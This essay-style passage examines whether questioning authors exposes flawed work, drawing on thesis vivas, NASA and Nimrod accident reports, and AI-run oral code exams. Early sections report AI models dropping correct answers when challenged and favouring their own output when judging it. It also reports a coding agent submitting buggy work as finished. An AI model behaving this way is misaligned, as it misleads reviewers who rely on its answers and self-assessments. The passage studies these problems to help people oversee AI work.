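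The result for a single model is arguably more useful to an examiner, who normally has one author and wants to know which parts of its work to distrust. A model was not noticeably more or less likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which it was consistent (p = 0.66). If an AI gave the same answer about chapter three in every session but different answers about chapter five, the examiner would therefore have little reason to trust chapter three more.

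One reply is that an examiner could still use contradictions to find errors, even if agreement proves little. If an AI says that a module counts to the left and later says that it counts to the right, at least one answer is wrong, however consistent the model is on average. That seems correct, but it only helps if the examiner can find out which answer is wrong.

### Giving way under challenge

Examiners often express doubt to see whether the author can defend a claim. This works well if authors give up wrong answers and keep right ones. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions by arguing against their answers. The chatbots changed from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. These models are now old, so current ones may be steadier.

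Even a modest tendency to back down can make a challenge much less informative. Suppose an AI answers 80 of an examiner's 100 questions correctly and, when challenged, drops 15% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It then drops 12 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

| | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Share correct at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers it keeps | 68 | 10 | 87% |
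| Answers it drops | 12 | 10 | 55% |

Before the challenge, the examiner could be 80% confident in any given answer. Afterward, the examiner could be 87% confident in the answers the AI kept, which is a small improvement. More than half of the answers it dropped were also right, so an examiner who assumed every dropped answer was wrong would be mistaken more often than not. If the AI dropped right and wrong answers at the same rate, the examiner would learn nothing from the challenge about which answers were right.

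Truthful people also change their answers when challenged. Zajac and Hayne (2003), in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, found that cross-examination led young children to change their answers about an event they had experienced, including correct ones. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony*, found that it made adults less accurate too. These witnesses had no reason to lie, and the questioning itself made their evidence worse, so this is a problem with cross-examination as much as with AI.

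Courtroom questioning is an extreme case, however. A lawyer may want to discredit a witness, and often does so with leading questions that suggest the answer. A thesis examiner or design reviewer does not need to do this. Asking "Are you sure the camera turns right?" puts pressure on the author but gives them no new information. Asking which line of code turns the camera also tests the claim, but the author has to look at the code to answer, and the reviewer can check the line.

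An examiner can also measure how easily an AI abandons an answer when challenged, which would be hard to do with a person. She could tell one copy of the AI that its answer looks wrong and ask another copy to find evidence for the same answer. If the first copy withdraws the answer but the second finds a sentence that confirms it, she can disregard the withdrawal.

### Judging their own work

A reviewer might ask the author which part of the work is weakest. A good human author can often answer this, which saves the reviewer a lot of time. An AI can do the same only if it can tell its good work from its bad work.

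Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It held the models to the standards it expects of people, and in October 2026 the best ones scored 65% on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models the following month, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The models' work therefore had faults, but these scores don't show whether the models could have found them. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies in which language models acting as judges systematically favored their own output. An author with this preference is likely to miss faults in its own report that a colleague would see, so its assurance that the report is finished is weak evidence.

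A model's preference for its own work is only indirect evidence about how well it would answer questions, because a model can overrate a report and still answer specific questions about it correctly. An AI might rate its camera design as excellent and also state correctly that the camera will turn left. The preference is a reason to ask an AI author questions whose answers someone can check, rather than asking for an overall judgment.

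People also submit work that isn't ready. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Of the pull requests that projects accepted, 45.1% of the agent's and 41.5% of the developers' own needed changes first. The amount of revision did not differ significantly either. Bug fixes were the most common change to the agent's work, so the agent had often submitted code with bugs as finished, but the developers submitted unready work about as often.

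Asking a different model to judge the work may help with a model's preference for its own output. The benefit might be limited, though, because leading models from different companies made highly correlated mistakes in several studies that Mancoridis and Hitzig also cite. A second model may well read the same two sentences about angles and miss the same conflict.

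## How often a thesis defense changes the examiners' verdict

British thesis defenses, or vivas, offer a fairly direct way to measure what questioning adds once experts have read the work. In *Experiencing the viva*, a chapter of advice for history students, Corfield and Hitchcock (2022) explain that the examiners write a preliminary report with a provisional recommendation before they meet the candidate. If their final recommendation differs, something changed their minds in between. Researchers have rarely compared the two recommendations, mainly because vivas are private and permission to watch one is hard to get.

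### What examiners think a defense is for

Poole (2015), in *Examining the doctoral viva*, surveyed 27 academics in the education departments of 16 British universities and interviewed seven of them. Most wanted to keep the viva, but they disagreed about its purpose. One said that if a thesis was brilliant, he mainly wanted to confirm that the candidate had written it, and the conversation then usually turned to publications. Others valued the viva as the candidate's chance to shine. One academic thought it examined the links between the thesis and the candidate, but saw no real reason to hold one because the examiners could raise their questions without it.

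Another described a viva in which the external examiner pointed out a missing comma and then told the candidate she had passed. He thought the examiners should have stayed at home and mailed their comments.

The academics also disagreed about the standard a thesis must meet. Universities usually require an original contribution, and one respondent was sure that examiners can tell when a candidate has made one. Another had worked in doctoral education for 16 years and had never discussed originality with anyone, in a viva or elsewhere.

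Houston (2018) interviewed 43 people involved in British doctoral examinations, across many subjects, for *A study of the PhD examination*. They mentioned much the same purposes for the viva as Poole's respondents: checking authorship, letting candidates explain weak passages, giving feedback, and marking the candidate's entry into the profession. One examiner said the viva had become a sort of ritual because so few people fail.

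The examiners were divided on whether authorship needs checking. Some called it a main purpose of the viva, while others thought it unlikely that a candidate had not written the thesis. One scientist argued that making up data convincingly would be harder than collecting it. But the other examiner in the same case recalled a viva elsewhere in which the examiners suspected that someone else had done the statistics. When asked, the candidate admitted this and said they had not understood the results, though the statistics may still have been correct.

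### Ten vivas with an observer in the room

Houston also sat in on ten vivas at six universities. In a later interview, *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination*, she said the viva changed the outcome in three of them, twice for the better and once for the worse. She added that examiners base most of their judgment on the thesis, and that a viva would rarely save a thesis that was going to fail.

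Most of the examiners she interviewed agreed. Several said the viva had confirmed their impression of the thesis, and one could not think of a case in which a viva had changed anything basic. Some disagreed, including one who considered the viva far more important than the thesis because a supervisor may have written much of a good thesis.

Eleven people, eight of them examiners, volunteered rough weights for the thesis and the viva. On average they gave the thesis 79.5% and the viva 20.5%, and nobody gave the thesis less than 70%.

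These weights help to explain why a viva could matter a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others, although examiners don't add up marks this way. Suppose the thesis counts for 80%, the viva for 20%, and the pass mark is 50. A candidate whose thesis earns 70 passes even with a viva mark of zero. A thesis that earns 55 needs at least 30 in the viva, and one that earns 40 needs at least 90. A thesis that earns less than 37.5 fails even with a perfect viva. This fits the view of Houston's examiners that the viva matters most for "wobbly" theses.

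Houston observed only ten vivas. Even if she had chosen them at random, three changes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. She couldn't choose at random, because the candidate, the supervisor and the examiners all had to agree to an observer. Some supervisors refused because they were worried about their candidate, and none of the ten candidates seemed to her to be at risk of failing, so she probably missed many of the vivas in which the result was most in doubt. The examiners may also have behaved better because she was there, although she thought they soon forgot about her.

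### Questions that changed an examiner's mind

In the case that got worse, the candidate had studied how an animal species reacts to predators. The internal examiner expected to ask for a few small changes. The statistical analysis was inadequate, but the examiner could not tell why from the thesis. The viva showed that the candidate "literally didn't know enough" statistics. The examiners spent much of the meeting explaining which tests were valid for the data and how to present the results. They admired the experiments but thought the poor analysis did not do them justice. The candidate passed with major corrections, which affected every chapter and were due within nine months.

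The candidate's career plans also seem to have affected the verdict. After hearing that the candidate had a research job lined up, the internal examiner said that getting the thesis right really mattered. A different examiner told Houston that he or she might ask for less from someone leaving science. A candidate with other plans might therefore have received a milder verdict for the same thesis and answers.

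Good answers helped a candidate in another case. The thesis had no general introduction and no discussion of how the results fitted into the field, which the external examiner had never seen before. The examiner had real doubts before the viva and wasn't convinced until quite far into it. The candidate sometimes struggled with the questions, but showed a reasonable understanding of the research and explained that the work had been done largely alone, often with a need to look for help. The candidate passed with major corrections. The examiner said the viva had confirmed the view that the candidate should pass, so this could count either as a changed verdict or as a doubtful one that became firm.

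In both cases the examiners had noticed the problem when they read the thesis, and they used the viva to find out its cause. Another examiner described this as asking whether a student had merely explained something badly or did not understand it, and said that a lack of understanding would push the verdict toward major corrections. Two candidates could therefore submit the same flawed chapter and get different results. That makes sense for a university, which is judging the candidate as well as the thesis.

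Questions can also bring out facts that readers could not have guessed from the thesis. One candidate had compared two primate groups of unequal size, which weakened the comparison. When the examiners asked, they learned that the groups had once been the same size, but nine animals had disappeared while the candidate was back in Britain renewing a visa. In an immunology viva, the candidate explained that a more experienced colleague had done most of the molecular work, and the external examiner suggested saying so in the thesis.

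### The figures from South Australia

The largest set of results comes from the University of South Australia, which made an oral defense compulsory in 2016. In an evaluation published in 2025, Alistair McCulloch, Cassandra Loeser and Rachel Bageas compared the preliminary recommendations for 357 candidates, examined between 2019 and 2023, with the results after the defense. Student Voice AI's *Viva results and candidate experience need separate scrutiny* summarizes the evaluation from its abstract and excerpts.

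| Result after the defense | South Australia | Houston's ten vivas |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 232 (65%) | 7 |
| Higher | 120 (34%) | 2 |
| Lower | 5 (1.4%) | 1 |

In both studies, about a third of the results changed. One of Houston's ten results was lowered, compared with 1.4% in the other study. If every viva had a 1.4% chance of lowering the result, ten vivas would include at least one such case about 13% of the time. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, but this is weak evidence that they agree because one set has only ten cases.

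Examiners lowered only five of the 357 results, which is few if questioning is meant to catch faults that readers missed. But they raised 120, and if they were right to do so, judging the written thesis alone would have given a third of the candidates too harsh a result.

### Why results mostly go up

A reader often can't tell whether something odd in a thesis is a mistake. If the candidate can explain it, the examiners can drop the objection and raise the result. The inspection meetings in the Hawaii experiment were likewise better at ruling out false alarms than at finding new faults.

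Results could also rise for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work. One of Houston's examiners said that examiners become more sympathetic to a candidate who defends a weak thesis well. Sympathy may be fair to the candidate, but it doesn't improve the thesis. In several of Houston's cases, though, the examiners accepted an explanation and then asked the candidate to add it to the text, which does improve the thesis.

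Some of the imbalance may come from the rules. According to Corfield and Hitchcock, examiners can raise their provisional verdict after the viva but not lower it. This rule can't apply everywhere, since both studies include lowered results. Where it does apply, an examiner with doubts has a good reason to start with a low recommendation, because a high one can't be lowered later. A count of changed verdicts would then show many increases and no decreases, even if the questioning often uncovered serious faults.

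Examiners' verdicts can also change because they confer with each other. They judge the thesis independently and usually compare their views before the viva, according to Times Higher Education's *Are PhD vivas still fit for purpose?* If one examiner wants major corrections and the other wants minor ones, they have to agree on a verdict, and they might have reached the same compromise by telephone without the candidate. Student Voice AI likewise warns that the South Australian figures don't separate the effect of the defense from the rest of the process. Separating the two would require letting some pairs of examiners confer and decide without meeting the candidate.

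Neither study gave the same thesis to a second pair of examiners, so neither shows how much verdicts vary from one pair to another. If two pairs would often disagree about whether corrections were minor or major, some of the changes after a defense may just be examiners reconsidering a borderline case.

### Corrections that leave the verdict unchanged

A defense can have an effect without changing the verdict, because the most common result in Britain, a pass with minor corrections, covers a wide range of work.

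One of Houston's candidates compared media policy in three countries. The examiners doubted that the countries were comparable, because they seemed to be at different stages of development. They also found new information in the conclusions, which left one of them "totally bemused". These are close to global flaws, since they concern whether the comparison can support the argument and whether the conclusions follow from the earlier chapters. The candidate defended the choice of countries and insisted that everything in the conclusions had appeared earlier, but conceded that one point was a bit bizarre. The examiners asked for new conclusions, a new abstract and a more analytical thesis, but classed these changes as minor corrections and allowed three months for them.

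In another case the candidate submitted two documentary films and a written statement about them. The external examiner told Houston that vivas matter more for such work because the examiners are judging the relationship between two distinct types of material. The examiners were impressed by the films but thought the statement was fragmentary. This candidate was also given minor corrections, which were to rewrite the statement's introduction and literature review and make the whole thing coherent.

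In one viva, the requested changes sounded large to Houston, and she was surprised when the examiners called them minor. She suspected they did so because the candidate was short of time. If examiners choose the category of changes partly to suit the candidate's schedule, it is a rather crude measure of what they found wrong.

A list of the corrections would be more informative, especially if the examiners marked which ones they had planned before the viva. In the media policy case, the examiners had evidently read the conclusions closely enough to be puzzled by them before the viva, so they might have asked for the same changes without one. The candidate's answers could still have helped them decide what the new conclusions should contain.

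### Examiners' conduct and consistency

A defense can also unfairly worsen the examiners' verdict. One of Poole's interviewees described a Japanese candidate who could not bring herself to challenge the examiners' authority and hardly spoke. The examiners concluded that she had not understood the questions, but the interviewee believed they were wrong. The same interviewee had seen non-native speakers misunderstand a question and answer a different one. Poole also cites Tinkler and Jackson's warning against treating quick thinking as intellectual competence, since some people need time to work through a problem.

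Some examiners behave badly. An academic who had taken part in about sixty vivas told Poole that he had seen friction in about four of them, each time because one examiner was aggressive, pompous or arrogant. Poole also reports another professor's estimate of about 5%. In *Suggestions on the future of the UK Viva*, Stephenson and Jackson (2025) found that about 90% of candidates reported a neutral or positive experience. Some of the others used words such as "traumatising", even though they had passed.

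Stephenson and Jackson also surveyed 326 British examiners, and 97.2% of them wanted some improvement. The most popular was more careful selection of examiners, which 73.9% supported. But the survey began with a summary of known problems, and academics who were unhappy with the viva may have been more likely to respond, so support among examiners in general is probably lower. Some respondents wanted to abolish the viva, while others thought the closed British format was the best in the world once examiners had proper training.

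Policy and practice also vary between countries. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025) found considerable differences across three locations, which significantly affected how vivas went. Stephenson and Jackson note in *Student experiences of the closed-door PhD and Doctorate level viva voce* that British candidates can't appeal on the grounds of an examiner's conduct or expertise, whereas 87% of institutions across 32 European countries allow appeals against the final decision.

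Many British universities now appoint an independent chair, and five of Houston's ten vivas had one. Chairs can stop an examiner from bullying a candidate, but they usually come from another field and can't tell whether a technical criticism is fair. Houston's colleagues complained that some chairs had not read their guidelines and tried to join in the examination. Houston suggested recording vivas instead, so that someone can check what happened if a candidate complains. Some of Poole's respondents worried that recording would make candidates more nervous.

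### Doctorates without a defense

Australia has traditionally awarded doctorates on the written thesis alone, at first because examiners would have had to travel so far. Examiners there typically send in their reports and never meet. One British academic told Houston about asking an Australian university for major revisions, inviting the other examiner to get in touch, and hearing nothing back.

British examiners tend to consider this system worse than their own, and one of Poole's interviewees called it inferior. But an examiner in Houston's study pointed out that the Australian system still functions, and that other scientists mostly judge a researcher's later work in writing too. None of these studies compared the quality of theses or graduates under the two systems, so the British examiners' preference may partly reflect what they are used to.

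Even a good comparison of verdicts could underestimate what a defense does, because it would cover only the theses that reach one. Corfield and Hitchcock explain that in France, examiners vet the thesis before the public defense, and candidates who fail at that stage do not get one. British departments review candidates' progress and should stop a hopeless thesis long before the viva. The low failure rate is therefore partly due to earlier checks. A long unsupervised report, whether written by a person or an AI, might do much worse under the same questions.

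As with architecture reviews, the prospect of questions may also improve the work. A candidate who knows that an expert will ask about the statistics has a good reason to learn them, or to leave out a method they can't explain. The prospect of questions may also deter cheating. Corfield and Hitchcock mention businesses that hire experts to write dissertations for a fee, and a customer would have to study the purchased thesis thoroughly to get through two hours of questions. If that puts most people off, examiners will almost never catch anyone, and a count of changed verdicts will make the viva look unnecessary. There is no direct evidence of how large either effect is.

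## What engineering design reviews have missed, and why

Thesis examiners rarely find out whether they missed a serious fault, but spacecraft reviewers sometimes do, when a spacecraft is lost and NASA appoints a board to explain why nobody noticed the problem. The boards' reports describe in detail which flaws in the design as a whole the reviewers missed, but they cover only projects that failed.

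NASA holds the preliminary design review before it commits to building a mission. Engineers have to show that their design can meet the requirements within the budget and schedule. At the critical design review, held before full-scale manufacturing begins, they have to show that the design is ready to build and test. The independent board described earlier reviews the project as a whole. Smaller reviews, which the contractor's own staff may run, cover individual boxes of electronics. A question about how a box works with the rest of the spacecraft can easily go unasked at both levels.

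### Genesis and the inverted switches

Genesis collected solar wind particles and returned them to Earth in a capsule in September 2004. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. Switches in the capsule were supposed to sense its deceleration in the atmosphere and start a timer that would release the parachutes. The parachutes never opened, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour, though most of the science survived.

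According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the switches were the wrong way round. Each contained a small mass on a spring. Deceleration should have pressed the mass against the spring and closed a circuit, but it couldn't because the switch was inverted. The technicians had installed the switches as the drawings showed. Somebody had to compare the drawings with the direction in which the capsule would decelerate to see the flaw. The redundant box of electronics didn't help because it had the same error.

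The parachute circuit came from Stardust, an earlier mission whose engineers had tested their switches in a centrifuge. Genesis needed more electronics than Stardust's box could hold, so the engineers split them between two boxes, turned the circuit cards by 90 degrees and moved the switches to a different card. They copied Stardust's requirement word for word. The electronics had to respond to a "descending X axial deceleration", but the requirement had no diagram showing which way X pointed.

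Lockheed Martin usually held an inheritance review when it reused hardware, but it didn't hold one here because the design had changed too much to count as inherited. Many engineers still thought of the parachute circuit as inherited and gave it less scrutiny than they would have given a new one.

The critical design review of the box lasted four hours and covered 148 pages of charts, or about 97 seconds a page. The switches appeared in two diagrams and in a note about a planned centrifuge test. The review produced no action items about them. The board suspected that the reviewers had looked less closely because they expected the test to catch any mistake.

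That would have been reasonable, but the team canceled the test after the review, mainly because the box was four months late. Instead, they lifted the box quickly by hand to check that the circuit closed, which was never meant to show whether the switches faced the right way. The engineer responsible for the box checked the direction by comparing the drawings with Stardust's. He was an electrical engineer without the experience to read complex mechanical drawings, so he got it wrong, and no one else checked.

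Managers learned of the change from a single line on a chart shown at two meetings in September 1999. The line ended "moved to unit test; separate test not required." They assumed that the unit test would check the direction of the switches, and nobody later remembered any discussion of the line. The board thought that asking what the line meant would probably have exposed the problem. For example, a manager could have asked which test would show that the switch closes when the capsule slows down, and then asked to see the result.

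It was also unclear whose job it was to ask. One engineer had worked out when the parachute should open, another was responsible for the parachute, and a third for the electrical side of the box. Each thought someone else was responsible for the switches. Lockheed Martin's chief systems engineer thought he was, but the others didn't know this. He held three positions at once, and he also chaired the critical design review of the box. Having the right person at a review may therefore achieve little if he has no time to look at the details.

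In 2000, NASA had another chance to find the error. After two Mars missions failed, JPL set up a "Red Team" to check whether Genesis was ready to launch. The reviewers had about three days to read the material and meet the engineers. The group that examined the box specialized in electrical power, and when it heard that the parachute circuit was inherited, it looked no further. A second group later took over all of entry and landing but concentrated on aerodynamics. It planned to consult the avionics group about the parachute circuit but never did, because the Red Team had no rule requiring anyone to complete such actions.

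The board concluded that technical reviews had become "too superficial and perfunctory", and recommended making them longer and more detailed rather than holding more of them. That seems sensible. But a centrifuge test would probably have found this flaw even if nobody had asked a good question, so making sure the test took place was one of the most useful things a reviewer could have done.

### Mars Climate Orbiter and the wrong units

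Mars Climate Orbiter, one of the two failed Mars missions, was supposed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars as it entered orbit on September 23, 1999. It probably came within 57 kilometers, and the lowest altitude it could survive was 80 kilometers.

Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. It occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the flywheels, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's software on the ground calculated the size of each push for the navigators at JPL. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the specification called for newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the software's output as 1, which the navigators took to mean 1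 newton-second.

The orbiter also fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had assumed it would behave much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were lopsided, so sunlight kept turning it. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

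The people who navigated the orbiter had not attended its preliminary or critical design review. They took over shortly before launch from a different team, which had handled navigation during development. The board thought they might have learned enough about the spacecraft at the reviews to resolve the discrepancies they later saw.

Even a well-run design review could have missed the units error, because the specification was correct. If a reviewer had asked which units the file would use, an engineer could have pointed to the specification and sincerely answered newton-seconds, and the navigators' documents would have listed the same units. In the camera example, a reviewer can find the conflict by comparing two written descriptions, but here the software conflicted with its description, so somebody had to check the software's output.

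The orbiter made the same calculation on board, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these results early on with the tracking data might have revealed the error.

The navigators also had a chance to ask about the problem during the flight. They started using the files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the thrusters. The evidence was hard to interpret because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, where tracking couldn't measure it directly. The navigators also relied on email instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and failed to get their concerns across to the spacecraft team or management.

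On September 27, 1999, four days after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, its navigation team consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The units error was found two days later. Finding it might have taken longer in the spring, since people presumably look harder once a spacecraft has disappeared, but the navigators had five months before the loss to raise the discrepancies with the engineers.

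JPL's director, Edward Stone, called the cause of the Mars Climate Orbiter's loss a "simple error" that the laboratory had been unable to recognize and correct (JPL, *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*). In its second report on the loss, the investigation board found that the project had not held managers accountable for getting the right people to reviews and making sure that they asked the right questions and got adequate answers. The board recommended that managers be held accountable for this (NASA, 2000).

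### The Nimrod safety case

The engineers on Genesis and Mars Climate Orbiter didn't know anything was wrong. Questioners face a harder problem when authors know their work is unfinished and don't say so.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, published in 2009. Because the fire required both the leak and the hot pipe, an engineer who considered either alone could have missed the danger.

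The Nimrod had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, calls the safety case "riddled with errors" and concludes that it missed the key dangers.

BAE Systems presented the work at handover meetings in 2004. According to the summary of Haddon-Cave's findings in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left "Open" and "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. This falsely reassured the project team and QinetiQ.

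Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's complaint that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". Even a fairly simple question, such as how many hazards were still open, might have been enough to stop the handover. Anyone with the list of hazards could have checked the answer, whereas a company that wants to be paid can just say yes when asked whether the work is finished.

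However, a count would not have revealed that fuel could reach the hot pipe. Somebody would still have had to investigate the open hazards competently. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) he described the deeper causes as organizational and managerial. Better questions at two or three meetings might not have overcome those causes.

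### A question that worked, at the Citicorp Center

In 1978, a question apparently led the structural engineer William LeMessurier to recheck the Citicorp Center, a 59-story Manhattan tower he had already finished. The tower stands on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995), a *New Yorker* article based largely on LeMessurier's own account.

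In this account, a student phoned LeMessurier to say his professor thought the tower's columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier explained why they weren't. He then decided to use the tower as an example in his own teaching and worked out what would happen if the wind struck it diagonally and pushed on two sides at once. New York's building code required engineers to consider winds only if they hit one side squarely.

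If a diagonal wind pushes as hard overall as a direct one, each of the two sides it hits receives 1/√2 of the force, or about 71%. In half of the tower's main braces, the two forces add up to about 141% of the direct load, and in the other half they cancel out. This is consistent with the 40% increase LeMessurier found in some braces.

The braces could probably have withstood this, but he had recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints together instead of welding them, as he had intended. His firm had approved the change without considering diagonal winds. The weight of the building presses each joint together, so the bolts have to resist only the remaining pull:

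load on the bolts = pull from the wind − push from the building's weight

Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight pushes with a force of 75, so the bolts have to hold 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, they have to hold 65, an increase of 160%. These forces are invented, but LeMessurier reported the same 160% increase. Bolts and mid-side columns can each be safe on their own, so this was a global flaw if his figures were right.

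LeMessurier estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that reduced the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would hit New York about once every 16 years. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night, and the public didn't learn why until Morgenstern's article.

It is unclear who asked the question. Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, wrote her 1978 thesis on the tower. She recalled that when she asked LeMessurier's firm about diagonal winds, an engineer there reassured her. Lee DeCarolis, who had been an architecture student in New Jersey, later said he was the caller LeMessurier remembered. Both may be right. If so, Hartley asked the better question and was reassured, while DeCarolis's mistaken complaint about the columns prompted a thorough recalculation. The result seems to have depended more on who answered than on what the student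 asked.

The danger is also in dispute. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recalculated the wind loads and concluded in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base Columns* that diagonal winds were not the threat LeMessurier had thought. The 141% figure above holds only if a diagonal wind pushes as hard as a direct one, which a wind study can test. If Park and colleagues are right, the emergency may have been a false alarm, though the student's question still exposed a gap in the firm's checks.

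### What the failures have in common

In all three failures, people accepted an answer or a number that nobody had properly checked. The other likely causes were less common. Trust in earlier designs contributed to both spacecraft failures. So did having the wrong people at the reviews, which Parnas and Weiss had already listed as a review failing in 1985. The lack of an owner was clearest on Genesis, though Mars Climate Orbiter also had no systems engineer to connect the navigators with the spacecraft team during the flight.

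NASA's board compared its findings on Mars Climate Orbiter with seven other investigations and studies, and problems with reviews appeared in six of the eight. Problems with testing and with risk management also appeared in six, so the comparison doesn't show that reviews were a particular weak point.

Accident reports also provide very little evidence of how often reviews fail. Suppose reviewers catch 95 of every 100 serious design flaws, and two of the five they miss each destroy a spacecraft. Investigators will write reports on those two flaws, but no board will study the 95 that reviewers caught. Successful missions may also have had four-hour reviews and absent navigators. And the boards already knew what had gone wrong when they judged which questions would have exposed it, which makes those questions seem more obvious than they were.

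Systematic data on software reviews are better than those on spacecraft reviews. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch about 60% of software faults, though the share varies widely between studies. This figure doesn't separate local faults from global flaws. If global flaws are harder to find, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them.

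Lutz (1993) came closer to counting the flaws that reviews miss. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, she examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from requirements that didn't match what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Both missions succeeded, so these errors were not chosen for having caused a famous disaster. They suggest that global flaws often remain until the parts are integrated, but Lutz did not count how many the earlier reviews had caught.

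## Whether an author who answers well has produced good work

A smooth design review is reassuring only if designers who answer well also tend to produce good designs. Accident reports can't show this, because they cover only failed designs. Researchers in computing education have more useful data, since they can grade a student's program separately from the student's answers about it.

### Working programs that students couldn't explain

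*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports a study from 2020, before generative AI was common, in which students on an online programming course in Finland answered questions about programs they had just submitted. In one exercise, they wrote a function that joins a musical note's name and pitch, so that G and 4 become G4. Of the 72 students whose programs passed every automatic test, 27 (38%) got at least one of three questions wrong. In another, they wrote a program that used one loop inside another to print countdowns for three rockets. Of the 66 students whose programs passed, 20 (30%) gave a wrong answer. Some said that the inner loop prints "Lift off!", when it prints only the countdown.

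When the researchers asked where the function's input values came from during a test, 27% of the students with passing programs got it wrong, compared with 8 of the 11 whose programs failed. A wrong answer was therefore a sign that the program might have failed, but most of the wrong answers still came from students whose programs worked, because so few programs failed.

Students' answers to the questions about the function also helped predict how they would do later. Among students whose programs passed, those who answered everything correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who got something wrong. After the rocket exercise, the gap was smaller, 86% compared with 71%, and could easily be due to chance.

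A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the student didn't understand. One student wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed", which is false as written but may be a clumsy way of saying that the rest of the program can't use it. Many of the students were not native speakers of English. They also got the same points whatever they wrote, so some may have been careless.

Lehtinen also worked with Santos and Sorva on software that writes such questions, which they describe in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021). The software asked the questions but didn't conduct an examination.

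### The examinations at Bar-Ilan

Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, had AI conduct entire examinations for an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In the spring of 2026, 247 students sat 546 examinations on three programming exercises. The course allowed them to use AI to write their code. The examining system uses three agents, each given different evidence, and all three normally run on Claude Opus 4.6.

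| Agent | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | The student's code and answers | Questions, and a score from 1 to 5 for each answer |
| Code Reviewer | The assignment and the code, but not the examination | A code quality score |
| Grader | The assignment and the transcript, but not the code itself | An oral score |

Sarne and colleagues separated the evidence so that clean code wouldn't raise the oral score and fluent answers wouldn't raise the code score. The separation is incomplete because the Grader also sees the lines of code that the examiner quoted, the examiner's scores, and the Code Reviewer's opinion of whether the code looks machine-generated.

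Each student works alone at a locked-down computer and has 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about particular lines of their own program, which is shown on the screen. After a good answer, the next question is harder. For example, one program had an empty signal handler, a function that runs when the program is notified of some event, and did its printing elsewhere. When the examiner asked why, the student replied that printing inside the handler would make it impossible to keep track of the signals and would be hard to maintain. The examiner gave this 3 out of 5 because the reasons were sensible but left out the main one, that printing inside a handler isn't safe. To earn a 5, a student has to explain both what the code does and why, in terms of how operating systems work.

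Sarne and colleagues also recorded whether each student seemed to have written the code, but didn't count this toward the grade. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, yet the student explained it well enough to score 92. Another student, who scored 69, wrongly claimed that a loop kept running past the command that stops it, then said they hadn't written that line.

The main results are rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the students in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

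| Correlation between | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral score and code quality | −0.014 | −0.106 | −0.073 |
| Oral score and grade average | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.419 |
| Code quality and grade average | 0.068 | −0.004 | 0.045 |

Before extracting any data, Sarne and colleagues chose the third exercise for their main test because the whole class expected an AI examination on it. On that exercise, the 95% interval for the correlation between oral score and code quality was −0.205 to 0.063. The interval for the correlation between oral score and the students' grade average in their other courses was 0.294 to 0.523.

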